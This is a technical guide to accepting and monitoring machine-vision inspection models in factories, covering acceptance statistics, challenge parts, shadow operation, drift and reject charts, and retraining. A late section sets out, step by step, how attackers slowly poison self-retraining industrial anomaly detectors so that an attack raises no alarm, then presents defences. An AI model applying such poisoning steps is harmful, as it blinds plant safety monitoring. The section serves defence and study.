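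Changes also occur together. A lamp at 80% and a lightly dusty lens may each be harmless alone but together push the miss rate over the limit. Testing every combination of seven changes would take too long, so engineers can test the pairs that are likely to coincide, starting with an old lamp and a dirty lens, which are likely to occur together just before the annual service.

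## Accepting the model on the line and watching it afterwards

Suppose a plant will only let a model sort real parts if its miss rate is below 1%. To work out how many defective parts the acceptance test needs, take a model that misses exactly 1%. It catches one defective part with probability 0.99, and n independent ones with probability 0.99ⁿ. The plant wants such a model to pass the test at most 5% of the time, so

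0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The test therefore needs 299 defective parts, and the model has to catch every one. If the plant allows one miss, the condition becomes

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and n rises to 473. Looser limits need far fewer parts.

| Miss rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Defective parts, none missed | Defective parts, one missed |
|---|---|---|
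| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even a model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would catch all 299 parts and pass the test only 22% of the time. After a single miss, engineers may be tempted to test 174 more parts and apply the 473-part rule instead. That would let a model with a 1% miss rate pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the plant has to choose one of the two tests before it starts testing.

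At a defect rate of 0.5%, inspectors must examine about 59,800 parts to find 299 defective ones. That is three days' production at the example plant and, at ten seconds a part, 166 hours of work. Inspectors who catch only four defects in five would need about 74,750 parts, and the defects they missed would be the ones that most need testing. Collecting 299 examples of the crack that turns up once a day would take ten months.

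Altered copies do not shorten the work. The formula multiplies by 0.99 for each part because each part is a new chance to fail, but a model that cannot see a particular crack will probably miss it in a mirrored copy too. If each part appears in m pictures and the results for pictures of the same part have a correlation of ρ, then N pictures are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies each of 30 cracked castings make 300 pictures. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 55, and with ρ = 1 only 30. Nobody knows ρ in advance, so the plant should count 30, which supports a miss rate below about 10%.

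A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of high accuracy. In the shaver study, Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had two classifiers tell fingerprints from smudges, and both were right on all 16 test pictures. The lowest accuracy L compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 0.83, from L¹⁶ = 0.05. A classifier that is wrong on one picture in six would still get all 16 right about once in twenty tries. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues advise caution about the result. Every test picture showed a defect, so the test measured how well the classifiers name defects, not how many they would miss.

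### Challenge parts

Defective parts are slow to collect, so plants keep the ones they have as challenge parts, which are real parts with known defects that staff run through the inspection station to test it. Under the EU's rules for making sterile medicines, quoted in *PDA Letter*, manufacturers should test automated inspection with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch. The rules set no fixed interval, according to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*.

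The interval between tests determines how much work a failed test causes. If the example plant runs its challenge parts every four hours and a test fails, it has to reinspect the roughly 3,300 parts that have passed through the station since the last good result.

Drug makers also run the same set many times. *Number of samples in PQ/validation* describes comparing people and machines on a set with about 20% defective items, repeated at least ten times. Repetition shows whether the station gives the same result when a vial arrives at a slightly different angle. It doesn't add new defects, so running a set with 40 defective vials ten times still tests the station on only those 40 defective vials.

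Running the same parts again does, however, make a change easier to detect, because the comparison doesn't depend on which defects happen to arrive that day. If the miss rate rises from 4% to 26%, as it did in the resizing experiment, and 30 challenge parts are typical of the line's defects, the station misses about one of them before the change and about eight after it.

Challenge parts and photographs of them must not have been used in training. Staff should put the identification number where the camera cannot see it, or a model trained on earlier pictures of the set could learn that a numbered sticker means NOK. The set should include good parts so that staff can measure false alarms. Handling deepens scratches and makes them easier to detect, so an inspector needs to check the set regularly and replace worn parts.

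### Shadow operation

Challenge parts cover only the defects someone has already found. In shadow operation, the model runs on live production and the plant records its decisions without acting on them, while the existing inspection still sorts the parts.

Running a model alongside the existing process, without acting on its predictions, tests it on outcomes that have not happened yet, so the test data cannot have leaked into training. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a trial in social services. A model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, while the existing process continued to decide who received help. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the share expected from earlier tests.

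Shadow operation can also expose faults that appear only under live conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for AI agents that control robots. Isolated tests revealed 60% of the faulty behaviour that the checks detected. The other 40% appeared only in shadow operation, including every case of unstable retrying, which depended on live timing. The shares may differ for inspection cameras, but cameras also have timing problems, for example when the conveyor runs faster than it did in the laboratory.

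For each part, the plant should record:

- the part number, time and camera settings
- the versions of the model, the threshold and the resizing software
- the score and the decision the model would have made
- the decision of the existing inspection, and anything learned later, such as a customer complaint

Keeping every image can be expensive. At one byte per pixel, the example plant's images take up 80 GB a day before compression. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) suggests storing a 2 KB list of features for each image instead, which would take up 40 MB a day. People cannot inspect a list of features, so the plant should still keep the images of all rejected parts and of every part that somebody checks.

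Most misses are hard to find. When the existing inspectors reject a part that the model passes, the model may have missed a defect, but a defect that both pass goes unnoticed. A detector with a 4% miss rate passes four defective parts a day among nearly 20,000 parts, and a random check of 500 would usually find none of them. Checking the passed parts with the highest scores, plus a random sample of the rest, is more efficient.

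Suppose that over 20 days the detector correctly rejects 1,920 defective parts. Each day, inspectors examine the 200 passed parts with the highest scores and 500 others chosen at random. They find 50 defects in the first group and one in the second. The random sample covers 10,000 of about 394,000 parts, so its single defect stands for about 39. The estimated miss rate is

(50 + 39) / (1,920 + 50 + 39) = 4.4%.

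The random sample could easily have contained no defects, or four, by chance. Allowing for this, the estimate ranges from roughly 3% to 12%, so the random sample matters even though it rarely contains a defect. Checking only high-scoring parts would have given an estimate of 2.5% and missed every defect that the model scored low.

Inspectors should make their own decision before they see the model's. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026), a trial at a kitchen-appliance factory, eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the part 82% less often once an AI cell inspected it. The study counts this as a lighter workload, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice what the cell has missed. *Automated Visual Inspection* warns that staff who recheck rejects may pass defective parts, and that the US medicines regulator might consider such rechecking unauthorised "testing-into-compliance".

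### Sending uncertain cases to people

A plant can use two thresholds, so that the model passes parts with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the rest to an inspector. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing from an international network of inspectorates, recommends considering an "undecided" result when the model's confidence is very low. The number of inspectors limits how far apart the thresholds can be. If the line changes and 1,000 parts a day fall between the thresholds instead of 100, the plant needs a rule for the excess, such as slowing the line or holding the parts, so that they aren't passed without inspection.

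The position of the uncertainty check matters too. In the inspection station that Sapoutzoglou and colleagues propose, an anomaly detector first accepts every shaver that scores below its threshold. Only the others go to the classifier that measures uncertainty and can refer a shaver to a person, so nobody reviews a smudge that the anomaly detector misses. The researchers have not yet tested the complete station.

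The same gap can arise when inspectors' duties change. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) proposes moving inspectors from scanning every metre of carpet to judging the cases that the model flags. Their labels then improve the model, but nobody measures its miss rate unless the inspectors also check some unflagged carpet.

### Release, delay and rollback

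The plant should write down its criteria before shadow operation starts, for the same reason that it sets limits before a lamp test. PIC/S makes an expert on the process responsible for defining the criteria, wants them documented and approved before testing, and expects the model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. A plant can only apply that rule if it has measured its own inspectors. If they miss 20% of defects, a detector whose miss rate is between 3% and 12% is an improvement, although it would fail a 1% limit. The example plant might set these rules:

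| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Release | After 20 days, the miss rate is below 15% and the false-alarm rate below 0.5%, both at 95% confidence, with every shift and supplier included |
| Delay | Too few defects have turned up to decide, or someone changed a lamp, camera or supplier during the trial |
| Roll back | The station misses five or more of 30 challenge parts, the model file's hash has changed, or nobody can explain a monitoring alarm within one shift |

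A station with a 4% miss rate would miss five or more of 30 randomly chosen defects less than 1% of the time. A station with a 26% miss rate would do so 92% of the time.

To be able to roll back a model, the plant has to keep the previous model together with its threshold and its resizing software, or keep enough trained inspectors to sort by hand.

*Annex 22* is still a draft. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, scheduled an expert workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026, and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) called it a draft in November. Even if adopted, it wouldn't apply to car parts, but its rules are more specific than most guidance for other industries.

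### Watching the inputs and scores

After release, the plant stops inspecting most parts by hand, so it needs indirect signs of trouble. The earliest signs appear in the input data. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a service that continuously compares the statistics of live data with a stored reference and raises an alert when they differ significantly.

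The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to make this comparison. Take one number per picture, such as its average brightness. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference pictures with a brightness of at most x, and F_day(x) the same share for today's pictures. The test measures the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_day(x)|.

With 1,000 pictures in each set, D exceeds 1.63 × √(2/1,000) = 0.073 by chance on about one day in a hundred. If brightness normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels and a fading lamp lowers it by 3, D is about 0.12 and the test raises an alarm.

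More pictures can make the test too sensitive. With 20,000 in each set, the limit falls to 0.016, and a drop of half a grey level is enough to trigger an alarm, even though it probably affects no decision. The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, but parts from the same coil look alike. Engineers can set a more realistic limit by calculating D for many pairs of ordinary days.

The reference should come from the period when the plant accepted the model. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) points out that industrial drift is gradual, as tools wear and material batches vary. If engineers compare each day only with the day before, a lamp can fade for months without any comparison failing.

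The test also detects only changes in the quantity it measures. Antialiasing, the change in the resizing experiment, barely changes a picture's overall brightness, so a brightness test would have found nothing. A test on the anomaly scores would have worked better, because antialiasing generally lowered them. A plant should therefore monitor brightness, sharpness and the model's scores.

### Watching the rejects

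The number of rejected parts is the easiest outcome to count. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 4%. On an average day, it wrongly rejects about 20 of the example plant's 19,900 good parts and catches 96 of the 100 defective ones, for a total of about 116 rejects. If the miss rate rises to 26%, it catches 74 defective parts and the total drops to about 94.

If the defect rate is steady, daily rejects vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √116 = 10.8. The drop of 22 is then about 2 standard deviations, which occurs by chance on roughly one day in fifty. Over four days the drop adds up to 88 while the standard deviation only doubles to 21.5, so the drop is now about 4 standard deviations and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

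A cumulative-sum chart does this adding up automatically. Each day it takes the shortfall below a level halfway between the two averages, here 105, and adds it to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + 105 − x_t),

where x_t is the number of rejects on day t. With an alarm limit of 27, the chart gives a false alarm about once in two years and detects this drop after about three days on average. In the table, a software update changes the resizing on the morning of day 4.

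| Day | Rejects | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | −14 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 121 | −16 | 0 |
| 4 | 96 | +9 | 9 |
| 5 | 90 | +15 | 24 |
| 6 | 99 | +6 | 30, alarm |

No single day is below 84, the usual limit of three standard deviations, so a chart of separate days would have stayed quiet.

The chart's weakness is that it assumes a steady defect rate. If the foundry improves and the line produces 77 defective parts a day instead of 100, a detector that still misses 4% also rejects about 94 parts. The chart cannot distinguish better castings from a worse detector, but running the challenge parts can, usually within minutes. In many plants the defect rate also changes from week to week. If the real standard deviation is 25, the limits must be wider and the same drop takes much longer to detect.

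False alarms make the count less sensitive. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, missing 22 more defects lowers the total from 295 to 273, a drop of only 1.3 standard deviations. New false alarms can also offset missed defects. If a dirty lens makes the model miss 22 more defects and reject 22 more good parts, the total does not change. The plant should therefore chart confirmed defects and false alarms separately.

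A backdoor does not show in any of these figures while its trigger is absent. The inputs, scores and rejects look normal, and the model catches the challenge parts. Even when someone uses the trigger, the effect can be tiny. In the earlier example with four marked castings a day, the backdoor removes about three rejects, less than a third of one standard deviation. Long monitoring without an alarm is therefore no reason to skip the searches described earlier.

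Customer complaints and tests later in production can reveal misses directly, but often only after weeks. The random checks of passed parts should therefore continue after release, though the samples can be smaller. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection models that keep learning, recommends regular audits on recent production data because errors can accumulate in such systems if nobody carefully monitors changes in production.

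### Retraining as a new release

When the line has changed permanently, the model needs new data. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, retrains the model only when its inputs differ clearly from those it has learned, which saves labelling costs. Updating can also make attack detectors much more accurate. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025), detectors that learned step by step from newly generated attacks reached 92.0% accuracy on a simulated chemical plant and 89.6% on a robot workstation, more than 20 points above the best earlier methods.

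Retraining can change a model's parameters in ways that make it worse at detecting a defect type nobody was considering. The retrained model therefore needs the same checks as the first one: data records, a clean split, challenge parts, a period of shadow operation and the written criteria. The PIC/S draft requires a justification whenever someone changes the model, the system or the process without retesting. It also excludes from critical applications any model that learns continuously during use, though GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing this exclusion.

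Passing the test becomes weaker evidence each time the same test parts are reused. A model with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of catching all 299 test parts. If engineers try ten such models and keep whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. PIC/S therefore asks for a record of how many times each set of test data has been used.

The greatest danger is retraining an anomaly detector on whatever it has passed. At a 4% miss rate, the example plant would add four defective parts a day to its normal pool, or 100 in 25 days. These defects are the hardest for the detector to catch, and many may look alike. A nearest-neighbour detector can learn such a group as normal and then pass more parts of the same kind, which also enter the pool. The pool also never receives the 20 good parts a day that the detector wrongly rejects, so the detector cannot learn to accept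 them. An inspector should confirm the new normal data before each retraining, paying extra attention to parts that scored just below the threshold.

### Poisoning a detector that learns from live data

An attacker can exploit this loop. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied autoencoders that monitor a plant's sensors and retrain regularly on new readings. The attacker controls one sensor and aims, for example, to make a full tank overflow by reporting a low water level. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

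The attacker gets round it by moving slowly. The simpler of two methods works like this:

1. Start from a normal stretch of readings and calculate one that lies halfway to the planned attack.
2. Test it on a copy of the detector. If it raises an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. Feed the largest step that raises no alarm into the plant and wait for the detector to retrain on it.
4. Repeat from the new position until the full attack raises no alarm.

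The second method uses the detector's gradients to calculate which change would most reduce its error on the planned attack. Both methods assume the attacker knows the detector completely.

They tried seven attacks on recorded data from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. When the detector processed sequences of two readings, the step-by-step method needed one to three poisoned stretches for six of the attacks and 11 for the other. With sequences of 30 readings, six attacks needed 5 to 39 poisoned stretches, and one failed.

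Longer sequences are therefore one defence, and they weaken detection only slightly. The detector's F1 over all SWaT attacks fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. A lower alarm threshold also helped, because it forces the attacker to take smaller steps. On SWaT, the threshold could be lowered from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, though a noisier plant might not allow such a large reduction. The third defence runs two detectors with different sequence lengths and raises an alarm if either one does. On artificial signals, an attack that needed eight poisoned stretches against one detector and five against the other needed 62 against both. This only delays the attack, but the extra steps give staff more time to notice it, and real changes in the process may undo some of the poisoning.

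In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, while its controllers were running, because recorded data cannot react to false readings as a running plant does. Each attack was meant to force a shutdown.

| False reading | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoned stretches |
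|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow too high for 3 hours | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Separator outflow too high for 2.9 hours | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Separator outflow too low for 2 hours | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Separator outflow stuck at one value for 1.9 hours | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, after the tampering had ended, so they gave operators no useful warning. The detector used sequences of 20 readings, which means longer sequences alone were not enough.

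The live process was much harder to poison than recorded data. The controllers responded to each false reading by moving valves, which changed other sensors and could set off the detector or shut the plant down too early. The attackers had to train two extra models, one to predict the other sensors and one to predict shutdowns, using many simulated trials that an intruder could hardly run on a real plant. Only the step-by-step method was stable enough to use. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that tests on recorded data are a poor guide to what such attacks achieve in a running process. The same caution applies to the defences, since the two-detector result comes from artificial signals.

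Ozbek and colleagues list unsafe retraining as one way bad data can get in, and their later SWaT tests contaminated stored training data. When a detector updates itself, its validation data may also come from the same falsified sensor as its training data.

Engineers can test for slow poisoning by falsifying readings in a copy of protected data from the acceptance period. For each version of the detector, they shift one sensor at a time and record the smallest shift that raises an alarm. Suppose the first version raises an alarm when a tank level reads 5% too high, and the next three do so at 7%, 10% and 14%. Each change looks harmless compared with the previous version, but comparing the fourth version with the first shows that an error must now be nearly three times as large to raise an alarm. The plant should then stop retraining and check the sensor against an independent gauge.

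### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of its advice also suits factories.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian cybersecurity centre that co-wrote the guidance, recommend testing first on purpose-built equipment, where simple tests allow quick changes. More realistic tests follow, including some with real hardware connected to the test system. The AI system should move into production only after enough of these tests, and testing should continue there. Shadow operation fits this last stage well, although the guidance does not prescribe it.

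For monitoring, operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and define thresholds for safe behaviour. The log should identify the AI system separately from people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell who or what made a decision. Operators also need to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. In the example above, 20 of 116 daily rejects are false alarms, which inspectors can tolerate. If the line made only one defective part a day, about 20 of every 21 rejects would be good parts, and staff might soon stop checking them closely.

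People should take part in critical decisions. The agencies urge particular caution where AI directly controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a system only advises, such as a model that recommends replacing a bearing, its recommendations can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes.

The guidance also tells operators to keep updating their models with new plant data to reduce false alarms and misses. Kravchik and colleagues' results show that this is risky when the updates are automatic. The same passage recommends validating models in a simulated environment before deployment and watching for data poisoning, so it is best read as advice to retrain under supervision.

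Failsafes should let an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should decide in advance how far performance can fall before they return to a system without AI, and their safety and incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies let each operator set these limits. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. A plant that plans to fall back on manual inspection should therefore have its inspectors sort parts by hand for a full shift from time to time, and measure their miss rate with the same challenge parts.
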